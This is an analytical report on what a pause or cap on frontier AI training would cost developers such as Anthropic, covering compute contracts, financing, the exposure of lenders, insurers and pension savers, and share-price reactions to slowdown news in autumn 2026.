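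Most of the other exits let Anthropic leave if a supplier fails to deliver, but not if Anthropic changes its mind. Google obtained a similar right when it rented chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Google could leave if SpaceX had not provided access to the chips by 30 September, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

If a government ordered the slowdown, two other kinds of clause could matter. A force majeure clause excuses a party for as long as it cannot perform its duties because of an event outside its control, such as a war, a flood or sometimes a government order. A change-of-law clause determines who bears the cost when new legislation makes a contract more expensive or partly illegal.

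A voluntary pause would normally trigger neither. A legal cap on training might, but a developer would have a weak case under an ordinary force majeure clause, because the cap would not prevent it from paying the rent or using the chips for inference. Lawyers could write a change-of-law clause for this situation, such as one that lets the customer defer payments while the law bars training. Tom's Hardware lists no exit for a new law, though a summary of a contract can easily omit standard clauses.

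Nscale charges Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. If a moratorium on data-centre construction stopped Nscale from finishing a building, Anthropic would get less computing but would also owe less.

### How much of the computing goes to training?

The cost of a limit on training alone depends on how a developer divides its chips between training and inference. Anthropic doesn't publish this split. It describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

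Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 to estimate how the company's computing spending was split. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, a total that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) also gives. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, which Tom's Hardware calculated as 27% of the total, down from 44% a year earlier. The 27% is an upper limit. Free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

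Kahn gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing in the same six months, which can't be right if all of Anthropic's computing cost $8.95 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries.

The 66% figure also overstates how much computing capacity a ban on training would idle, because the chips that run Claude for Anthropic's own staff could keep running. Staff use Claude heavily, and according to Mint, it wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

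### What would a stop cost?

Suppose a developer owes $40 billion a year for computing, all under fixed contracts, and uses 70% of it, or $28 billion a year, for training and research. If it stops all of that work for six weeks and finds no other use for the chips, it pays about $3.2 billion ($28 billion × 6/52) for computing it doesn't use. If it stops for a year, it wastes $28 billion. Moving half of the idle chips to paying customers halves both figures.

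The developer may also lose sales because its next model arrives late. Yeni Şafak reports that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic's computing costs equaled 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. At that ratio, the developer in this example would have sales of about $70 billion a year.

If 80% of those sales depended on having a new model, and all of those customers left for as long as it was late, a six-week delay would cost $6.5 billion and a one-year delay $56 billion.

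| | Six weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing paid for but not used | $3.2 billion | $28 billion |
| The same, if half the idle chips serve customers | $1.6 billion | $14 billion |
| Lost sales, if every customer for new models leaves | $6.5 billion | $56 billion |
| Lost sales, if one in five leaves | $1.3 billion | $11 billion |

Adding the idle computing to the lost sales would double-count some of the loss. The developer pays the $40 billion whether or not it pauses, so a pause reduces its cash over the year only by the lost sales, minus anything it earns by using the idle chips for other work. The first row shows how much computing it would have to buy again to do the same work later.

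The lost-sales figures in the third row are much too high for most slowdowns. Anthropic's customers move to its newest model when there is one, but without one, many would keep paying for the previous model, particularly if rivals had paused too and had nothing better to offer. A developer that stopped alone would lose more, because its customers can leave quickly. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many contracts let customers cut their use with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, according to Kahn.

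The example also assumes steady sales, but a fast-growing developer would mainly lose growth. In the third quarter, the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier spent about nine times as much as they had then. If a delay held their spending flat, Anthropic would keep its current revenue but miss the increase it needs to pay for computing in later years.

Anthropic may have another reason to fear delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If each model speeds up work on the next, a rival that kept going during a six-week pause could gain a lead of more than six weeks.

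Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. A rule that bound every developer would remove most of this disadvantage, but it would not reduce what Anthropic owes for computing.

### Chips lose value while they wait

Computing time on a five-year chip lease is worth most at the start, when few better chips exist. Suppose the value of an hour on a given chip falls by 30% a year as newer ones arrive. A developer that leaves the chips idle for the first year then loses 36% of the lease's value, while leaving them idle for the fifth year would lose only 9%. Six idle weeks at the start would lose about 4% of the value, though they make up only 2% of the lease's term.

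The 30% is an assumption, but the price of what chips produce is falling fast. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and late 2026, according to Morningstar data reported by Yeni Şafak. Better software and stronger competition also lowered prices, so the drop doesn't measure how quickly a chip ages.

The contract determines who bears the cost of the chips ageing. Anthropic bears it for the chips it leases from Broadcom. If Anthropic cancels its contract with SpaceXAI, SpaceX is left with ageing Nvidia chips and has to find another customer.

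### Could the idle chips serve customers instead?

If developers could sell the freed capacity to customers, a pause in training might even be profitable for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion to serve its paying customers, so each dollar spent serving them brought in nearly $7. Partner fees and marketing took about a fifth of the revenue. On these averages, Anthropic could sell extra capacity at less than a fifth of its usual price and still cover the rent.

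Anthropic also says that demand exceeds its computing capacity. But it still uses most of its chips for work other than serving customers, presumably because it expects future models to earn more than it could get by selling that capacity today. This suggests that Anthropic expects a long stop to cost it more than the rent on its idle chips.

The average return is also a poor guide to what a large, sudden increase in capacity would earn. In the example, the developer uses $12 billion a year of computing for inference. Moving half of the training chips to inference would add $14 billion, more than doubling its capacity to serve customers. Anthropic has absorbed growth like that before, when its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. But growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly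 strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation.

Customers also need time to find uses for more AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes large companies that still have only basic applications and a few agents, and little of the infrastructure they would need for more consequential work. Such companies are unlikely to rebuild their software during a six-week pause, but they might over a year, so shifting chips to serving customers would help a developer more in a long pause than in a short one.

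To sell the extra capacity quickly, a developer would probably have to cut prices for its existing customers too. Price cuts are already common. Anthropic lowered the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. Cheaper AI attracts more use, and an analyst at Morningstar argued that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. But if every developer stopped training at once, they would all be trying to sell spare capacity to the same customers.

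The type of chip matters less for Anthropic than for most developers, because its software can spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But it matters more if Anthropic wants to re-lease its capacity. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers Google's TPUs harder to re-lease than Nvidia chips because fewer companies can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom and Google together account for about $276 billion of Anthropic's commitments, most or all of it for TPUs, so the contracts that are hardest to cancel are mostly for chips that are also hard to re-lease.

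A developer can rent out its Nvidia chips, as SpaceX does. SpaceX trains its own Grok models and also rents computing to Anthropic, Google and Reflection, an open-source AI company that agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). But SpaceX signed these deals when AI developers were desperate for chips. A developer that paused alone might do as well, if its contracts let it sublet. In an industry-wide pause, other AI developers, the most obvious customers, would have idle chips of their own.

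### How long could Anthropic keep paying?

Anthropic could pay for a short stop. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If Anthropic spends 70% of next year's $70.7 billion on training and research, a six-week pause in that work would waste about $5.7 billion.

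A long halt to growth would be much harder to survive. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, and partner fees and marketing still took about a fifth of it, roughly $55 billion a year would be left for computing. The shortfall would be only about $16 billion in the year to September 2027, but computing payments then rise to an average of nearly $120 billion a year. Anthropic's cash and credit would run out around the end of 2030, or earlier once salaries are included. Cancelling the SpaceXAI deal could remove more than half of the shortfall after September 2027, if the deal is part of the $900.9 billion.

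A slowdown could make financing more expensive well before a developer ran out of money. Anthropic can pay some of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News. The increase would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, which would give it about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt, at the expense of existing shareholders.

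NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements. Its suppliers might prefer to renegotiate first. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Google is also a shareholder, so both would lose an investment as well as a customer if Anthropic failed. But both also sell their own AI models and might welcome a competitor's difficulties.

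## Which lenders, insurers and pension savers are exposed?

Amazon and Google chose to risk money on Anthropic, but many people fund data centres without having chosen the risk, because their savings reach the builders through bond funds, pensions and life insurance. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how this happens and who would lose money if Meta stopped needing the building.

### From a saver's dollar to Hyperion

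An asset manager might use money from a bond fund or a pension to buy a bond from Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle that borrowed $27.3 billion for Hyperion in October 2025. The money pays contractors to build the campus. Once the campus is ready, Meta will rent all of it, and the rent will pay the interest and eventually repay the principal.

Meta named the asset manager PIMCO as a buyer of the debt, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of it, according to Fortune (2025). Asset managers mostly invest other people's money, so if the bonds fail, their clients bear most of the loss.

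Meta owns 20% of the joint venture behind Hyperion, and funds run by Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%. Blue Owl specialises in private credit, which means privately negotiated loans from funds and other non-bank lenders. The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* calls the joint venture Beignet, but S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* describes Beignet as Meta's partner, which would put it on Blue Owl's side. Either way, the bondholders depend on Meta's rent.

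The owners put in much less than the lenders. Blue Owl's funds invested about $3 billion, according to the Journal, and Meta received its 20% stake for $1.3 billion it had already spent. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) puts the equity at about $2.5 billion. According to a press release reprinted in Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center*, Blue Owl's funds contributed $7 billion in cash, but part of Blue Owl's capital came from debt, which may explain the higher figure.

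The owners provided about 14% of the total funding, according to the Journal's figures. If Meta left and the campus sold for 14% less than it cost, the owners would lose their entire investment, and the bondholders would bear any further loss unless someone else covered it.

Meta has promised to cover at least part of the debt. If the debt costs 6.58% a year, its yield at issue, and all $12.3 billion in rent from Meta's first four-year lease goes to bondholders, the rent would cover the interest and repay about $5.6 billion of the loan. Roughly $22 billion would still be outstanding in 2033, when Meta could leave. Twenty years of rent at the same level would repay the whole loan.

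The bondholders need Meta either to renew its leases or to pay under the contract's residual value guarantee. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease in that period and certain conditions hold, it must make a payment that depends on the value of the campus at the time, up to a cap. If Meta left in 2033 and the campus sold for $15 billion, for example, the owners would get nothing and the bondholders would be $7 billion short. Meta would then have to pay some or all of that shortfall, depending on the cap and the conditions.

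Meta's shareholders would therefore absorb most of the loss. The bondholders would lose heavily only if the shortfall exceeded the cap or Meta itself could not pay. S&P rated the debt A+, well inside investment grade, because of Meta's backing. But Fortune notes that the yield was close to that of junk bonds, which is higher than the rating alone would suggest. Buyers may have wanted compensation for an unfamiliar structure as well as for the risk of default.

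A six-week pause in training would not affect any of this, because Meta would owe the same rent. Meta would also be the first to bear the cost of a construction delay. According to the investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, Meta must pay full rent even if the building is late, though it gradually gets credits in return, and must cover construction costs above 105% of the budget. Only a slowdown long or deep enough to make Meta give up the campus would threaten the bonds, but Meta's share price could fall on the day a slowdown was announced.

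The arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgements. The column points to a tension between keeping the debt off Meta's books and selling it to investors who believe they are taking Meta's risk. Meta has since used the same structure for its El Paso data centres, again offering four-year leases and residual value guarantees.

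### Banks and private credit funds

Banks lend to AI companies and also to the private credit funds that finance them, though the loans to funds are harder to trace. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put American and European banks' exposure to hedge funds, private credit and other non-bank financial firms at $4.5 trillion, or about 9% of their loan books, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF flags $4.5tn bank exposure to hedge funds and private credit*. A few banks had exposures more than five times their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. But most of these firms do many things besides financing AI, so $4.5 trillion is only a very loose upper limit on what banks had lent to AI through them.

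According to the Bank for International Settlements' (BIS) *Annual Economic Report 2026*, direct lending funds, which dominate private credit, quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years. These loans now make up about 15% of the funds' portfolios. They are larger than the funds' loans to other industries but have similar lengths and prices, which led BIS to question whether the funds are charging enough for the risk.

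The 15% includes ordinary software companies. Some of them sell products that AI could replace, so a slowdown might make those loans safer. The share that a slowdown would hurt is therefore probably well below 15%.

When a fund's loans go bad, its investors lose money before the bank that lent to it. For example, a fund might use $60 from investors and $40 borrowed from a bank to make $100 of loans, including $15 to AI and technology companies. If borrowers default on half of that $15 and the fund recovers half of what they owe, it loses $3.75. The investors lose about 6% of their money and the bank loses nothing. If all $15 became worthless, the investors would lose a quarter of their money, but the other loans would still be enough to repay the bank.

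This makes it unlikely that AI loans alone would ruin a bank that lends to a well-diversified fund. A fund that lent mostly to data centres would give its bank much less protection. Funds can also run short of cash while they still hold plenty of assets. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of the IMF's October stability report, notes that direct lending funds have promised many borrowers money on demand. In a crisis the borrowers might all ask for it at once, leaving less for other companies that need credit.

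Investors may want their money back at the same time. BIS reports that funds serving small investors have already faced rising withdrawal requests. Some funds sold assets to meet these requests, though their contracts did not oblige them to.

Several official assessments find that direct losses would be manageable. The European Central Bank simulated a severe shock to global private credit and found "limited" direct losses for eurozone financial institutions, according to the Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB added that this could change if these institutions' lending to AI grew quickly. In the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed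 private credit among vulnerabilities that were growing but might be less urgent than government debt.

The IMF's October stress test is less comforting, but it combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets, so its results can't be attributed to AI alone. Banks' capital held up overall, as MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with too little. The figure in the 2025 test was 18%, so most of the weakness was there a year earlier.

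### Insurers and pension funds

A life insurer promises fixed payments to its policyholders, so its own capital has to absorb any loss on its assets. Suppose an insurer has $100 of assets and owes policyholders $92, leaving $8 of capital. Its assets include $20 of private credit, of which the usual 15%, or $3, is in AI and technology loans. If those loans lose a quarter of their value, as the fund's did in the first case above, the insurer loses $0.75, or about 9% of its capital.

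If the insurer instead held $40 of private credit, with half of that in AI, the same rate of loss would cost it $5, more than 60% of its capital. Policyholders are affected most by whether their own insurer has concentrated its loans in this way, and an industry average would not reveal that.

According to an October 2026 commentary in Social Europe, concentration is a worry because private credit firms have been buying insurers and can fill the insurers' portfolios with their own loans. If the loans failed, the parent company could put in new capital if it had any. If not, healthy insurers might have to pay through the American states' guarantee funds, or the federal government might step in.

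Pension funds also lend through private credit, but many have far more to lose from falling share prices. Suppose a pension fund has $100 of assets, including $50 in shares and $10 in private credit, and 15% of that credit is again in AI and technology. A 20% fall in share prices would cost the fund $10, while losing a quarter of the value of its AI and technology loans would cost it less than 40 cents.

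The type of pension determines who bears the loss. In a defined-benefit scheme, which promises a set income, the employer (or taxpayers, if the employer is a government) must usually make up any shortfall. In a defined-contribution scheme, the saver has less saved for retirement. A 30-year-old can wait for prices to recover, but someone about to retire may have to sell shares while prices are low.

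A pension fund can also wait, as long as it has enough cash to pay pensions. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that pension funds and insurers now hold more assets that are hard to sell, and more derivatives, which can require them to hand over cash at short notice when prices move. Pension funds and insurers also rely increasingly on the same asset managers. If several funds needed cash at the same time, they might then try to sell similar assets, pushing prices down further.

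### Households and index funds

An index fund holds shares in proportion to each company's market value, so its savers have more of their money in AI companies as those companies' share prices rise. This also affects savers outside the United States who hold global funds, since American shares make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, according to BIS. Someone with $100 in a fund that copies this index has about $64 in American shares, and would lose about $13 if those shares fell by 20% and the rest stayed the same.

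The BIS also found that American households' share wealth has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010. The same percentage fall in share prices would therefore cost them more relative to their income now than it would have then. They would probably respond by spending less, and people who own no shares could lose their jobs as a result.

Some small investors have taken more risk through leveraged funds, which borrow or use derivatives to multiply gains and losses. A fund that doubles them falls by about 20% when the shares it follows fall by 10% in a day. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish report on the IMF's findings, says single companies' shares grew from 16% to 28% of leveraged funds as small savers used them to bet on AI.

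### Are falling shares or failing loans more dangerous?

The Social Europe commentary argues that if the seven largest technology companies lost much of their value, people would spend and invest less and specialist AI funds would suffer, but a financial crisis would follow only if banks, insurers and other mainstream institutions were in trouble. It finds little evidence that these institutions are heavily exposed to AI shares.

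Loans are different because banks and insurers must repay their own depositors and policyholders even if borrowers don't repay them. The commentary traces money from pension funds, insurers and university endowments to private credit funds, and from there to data centres whose future tenants may not generate enough income. If demand for computing is lower than expected, the builders default. Banks that lent to the private credit funds could then lose money even if they never lent to an AI company.

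Private credit firms also increasingly package loans into bonds with different levels of risk, as banks did with mortgages before 2008. Holders of the riskiest bonds take losses first, followed by holders of the middle layer, called the mezzanine tranche. According to the commentary, the public doesn't know how risky that middle layer is or who owns it.

This is a good argument about how a crisis could start, but it doesn't show how likely one is, because it includes no estimate of the losses. Hyperion also complicates the distinction between shares and loans, because Meta's guarantee moves much of the lenders' loss to Meta's shareholders if the project fails.

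Share losses can also reach lenders. Investors who borrow to buy shares must put up more cash when prices fall (a margin call), and those who can't must sell, which lowers prices further. In July 2026 this happened to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed to make large, concentrated bets on AI. Realtid reports that the IMF used it as an example of the danger. It did not cause a general crisis, and the IMF still described markets as resilient in October. But borrowing of this kind has grown, with hedge funds' share positions and borrowing against shares rising from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP after 2024.

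According to BIS, falling share prices can also raise borrowing costs. When a company's shares fall, the gap between what it owns and what it owes shrinks, so lenders see a greater chance of default and charge it more. After a large enough fall, lenders may charge every company more or stop lending. The smaller companies that depend on private credit would be among the worst affected, and they provide a large share of new jobs.

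The industry often finances its own customers, which could make this worse. Vamvakidis and Wu count 14 such deals since 2023. Investors in these deals provided about $300 billion in equity alongside $650 billion in debt, and AI companies promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If a developer in one of these deals fails, its supplier loses a customer and the value of its shares in the developer, and lenders may lose part of their loans. BIS adds that construction and engineering contractors have comparatively weak finances and would struggle if the cloud companies stopped building.

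Officials have become more worried as borrowing has grown. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist at the time, said that companies were financing the boom mainly with equity, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread through the financial system. A year later the hyperscalers accounted for 10% of new investment-grade bonds worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that the IMF now warns that AI-linked shares and credit make up a large part of the stock and credit markets. According to Realtid, the Bank of England had raised similar concerns in July about bond sales by the largest AI companies and about borrowing to buy shares.

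The IMF says an AI correction would not necessarily threaten financial stability by itself, but could become systemic if other weaknesses amplified it. It also notes that the core AI companies have been profitable so far (Bentzien 2026, *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*).

These warnings are mostly about the AI industry disappointing its investors. If a cap on training left existing models running, many data centres would keep their tenants. The cap would therefore be most likely to resemble the IMF's scenario if investors took it to mean that future demand would be much lower than they had expected.

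### Would people with money at risk oppose limits on AI?

The official reports show who could lose money, but it is mostly an inference that those people would apply political pressure. Some would have little reason to lobby, and others have reasons both to support and to oppose a slowdown.

Bondholders gain little from rapid progress. A Hyperion bond pays the same interest whether Meta builds superintelligence or uses the campus to improve its advertising. But bondholders could lose a great deal if Meta overspends in a race and gets into financial trouble. They have reason to oppose a limit on AI development that would bankrupt Meta, though they might welcome one that made its spending more cautious. Lenders to a developer that depends on its next model have a stronger reason to oppose limits.

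Savers would probably not lobby, as Olson's argument implies, and many may not know that their pensions hold AI loans. Asset managers are better placed to lobby because they are few and well organised, and their fees depend partly on the value of what they manage. But the largest managers also invest in the rest of the economy. BlackRock owns bonds in Hyperion and most of the El Paso venture, but also runs funds that hold shares in almost every large company.

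Regulators have responded to the danger by asking for less lending to AI. The IMF recommends stricter capital requirements for banks that lend to the sector, and limits on how much they can lend to it. These measures are meant to protect the banks, but they would also make data centres more expensive to finance and leave fewer lenders who might later need protection from a slowdown.

Investors who own a little of everything also have a financial reason to want AI companies to be more careful. If an AI company took a risk that harmed other companies, a pension fund that owns the whole market would bear those losses too. An investor who owns only AI companies would avoid most of them, and so may want the company to take the risk.

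Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the market, and a slowdown would cut the value of their shares by 10% and leave other shares unchanged. Suppose also that the slowdown would make an AI disaster less likely, and that the disaster would halve the value of all shares. The table shows how far the probability of a disaster would have to fall to offset the loss from the slowdown.

| | Fund with only AI shares | Fund with the whole market |
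|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $100 | $100 |
| AI shares in the fund | $100 | $30 |
| Cost of the slowdown | $10 | $3 |
| Loss in a disaster | $50 | $50 |
| Fall in the chance of disaster needed to break even | 20 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

The whole-market fund should accept the slowdown for less than a third of the safety benefit that the AI fund would need, assuming other companies don't suffer. If slower AI also delayed those companies' productivity gains and cost them 2% of their value, the whole-market fund would need a risk reduction of about 9 percentage points. If the slowdown cost every company 10% of its value, both funds would need 20 points, and owning the whole market would no longer be a reason for caution.

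Competition between AI companies gives these investors another reason to want restraint. BIS modelled the investment boom as a contest in which each company spends heavily because it expects a few winners to take most of the market. As they all spend more, the sector's total profit shrinks, and it can become a loss if AI falls short of expectations. A shareholder in one company might still want it to race because it could win, but a fund that owns all of them pays for every competitor's data centres and gains much less when one takes customers from another.

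The funds would find it harder to act on this interest. They too face Olson's collective action problem, since one fund would pay for a campaign that benefits them all. A single fund would also lack the votes at a company like Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority on most matters.

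## How have markets reacted when a slowdown looked more likely?

Share prices are a quick test of who would lose from a slowdown, because investors revalue a company as soon as they hear news about it. In the autumn of 2026, three events made some kind of slowdown look more likely. Dario Amodei called for slower development on Saturday 12 September, Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Anthropic delayed its next model on 30 November. AI shares fell after Amodei's essay and after the election, but Anthropic's shares rose on the day of its delay. Each time, investors were also reacting to other news.

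### 14 September: chipmakers fell, but some of their customers rose

On the Monday after Amodei's essay, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.9% and Nvidia fell 3.4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. But the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%, and more of its stocks rose than fell (Choe, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, 2026).

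Some of the largest chip buyers gained. By late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, though Amazon was down 1.6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. If progress slowed, he said, the hyperscalers could stop building and use the capacity they already had. Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell, but Nvidia and CoreWeave would lose orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

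The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose between 4% and 7.4%. Their shares had been falling because investors worried about competition from AI companies, so a slowdown would help them.

Interest rates could instead explain the losses. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% that day for the first time since 2023, oil prices were climbing, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates two days later. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow to build data centres, and the chipmakers that supply them. But they don't easily explain why software stocks jumped on the same day, so the news about AI probably mattered.

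SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because its shares might have dropped even without talk of a slowdown. Over the same weekend, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which postponed SoftBank's chance to cash in on its investment.

The losses didn't last long. By 29 September the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite were both above their levels before the essay, even though the ten-year yield had reached 5.25%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 9/29/2026* (2026). Both indexes set records a week later.

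Perhaps investors decided that the slowdown was only talk. Luria had pointed out that no lab had announced it would stop training. In *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm in Indiana, told Reuters that he would worry if he saw companies cancelling orders or construction deals. Reuters compared the episode to early 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek raised doubts about AI spending, but shares soon recovered.

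### 5 November: the sell-off after the election

The fall on 5 November was much larger. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, the Nasdaq 5.5% and Nvidia 9.3%, according to CNA's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. The chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17%. IBTimes UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* puts the total loss for companies in the S&P 500 at about $3 trillion.

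Many analysts blamed the fall on the election two days earlier, in which Democrats did well and voters backed restrictions on data centres. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports an estimate by UBS, a bank, that pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the lender OakNorth, told NDTV (2026) that data centres already under construction should keep AI progress on track through 2028, but that projects planned for later were at greater risk. If he is right, chipmakers could lose future orders long before AI developers run short of computing power.

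Investors knew the main results by Wednesday 4 November, when the S&P 500 had its best day in three months. If they feared for data centres, it seems odd that they waited until Thursday to sell.

AI infrastructure shares were already struggling on Wednesday, while the rest of the market rallied, according to Invesco's *What a slower AI buildout may mean for markets* (2026). A version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight reached a record. Investors may then have needed time to work out what the election results meant for construction, particularly in states that had elected Democratic governors. This helps explain the delay, but not why most shares rose on Thursday morning before the market fell so far.

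Other things may have contributed. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* lists profit-taking after Wednesday's rally and concern that AI shares had become too expensive. Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, also published a disappointing forecast, and its shares fell 9.5%. The ten-year bond yield fell that day, from 4.90% to 4.84%, so rising yields can't explain the drop this time.

AI shares had also been falling for a month. The chip index lost about 15.7% over eight trading days in October as investors worried about interest rates and how companies would pay for data centres, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back*. CoreWeave lost at least half its value between early October and the close on 5 November.

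Lenders were nervous about CoreWeave too. The cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record 12.7% of the insured amount per year. But Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, said the cost of similar insurance for major technology companies fell slightly after the election. This suggests lenders were more worried about heavily indebted builders than about the industry as a whole.

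Prices recovered only partly. The chip index fell 12.3% and then rose 4.2% the next day, as RTTNews' *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Regains Ground But Dow Sees Further Downside* (2026) reports, so it was still about 9% below Wednesday's close. The S&P 500 gained 2.5% over the following week.

On 20 November, AI shares pulled the S&P 500 down another 3.7% and the Nasdaq down 5.3%, according to La Nación's market report. On 2 December the S&P 500 was still 3.7% below its close on the day before the November sell-off. By then, the loss could not all be attributed to the election. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) also attributes November's fall to concern about AI companies financing one another and to a crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned and then returned.

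### 30 November: Anthropic's shares rose on the day of its delay

Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks when its shares had been trading for less than two weeks. The shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some reports gave a rise of about 8%, which was correct late that morning, New York time, when finanzen.ch published *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026).

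Some investors had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, so the market's reaction doesn't necessarily mean that investors liked it. MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market commentary, points out that this forced index funds to buy. Other investors could have bought earlier in the hope of selling to those funds at a higher price.

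Investors had other reasons for optimism. They speculated that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), and an announcement about encryption was reportedly coming. The shares had also risen on the previous two trading days.

The price rose another 4% on Tuesday, after index funds had finished buying. If their buying had caused most of the earlier rise, the price might have slipped once it ended. This is only weak evidence against the index explanation, because AI shares in general did well on Tuesday and the chip index gained 4.7%.

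The direct cost of the delay was probably too small to show up in the share price. On the earlier estimate, a six-week pause in training and research would waste about $5.7 billion of computing, which is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's value of roughly $1.23 trillion before Monday's rise. Even if lost sales doubled the cost, it would be under 1%. The share price had moved from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a high of $108.99 on 30 November, so a 1% effect would not be noticeable.

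If investors had thought that a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier, they would probably have sold heavily. The rise makes it unlikely that they thought so, though good news about revenue could have hidden a smaller loss in value from the delay.

### How an event study separates the news from the market

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They compare the share's actual return with the return that the market's movement would predict:

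unexplained return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average daily drift, which is close to zero and makes little difference over one day. Researchers estimate both from daily prices before the event. They then check whether the unexplained return is unusually large for that share, since every share moves a little for reasons unrelated to the market.

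Suppose Nvidia's beta is 1.7. The market fell 4.4% on 5 November, so the method predicts a fall of about 7.5% (1.7 × 4.4%). Nvidia fell 9.3%, which leaves 1.8 percentage points unexplained. If Nvidia's unexplained return is often 2 points up or down on an ordinary day, the study would find no clear sign that the election had hurt the stock.

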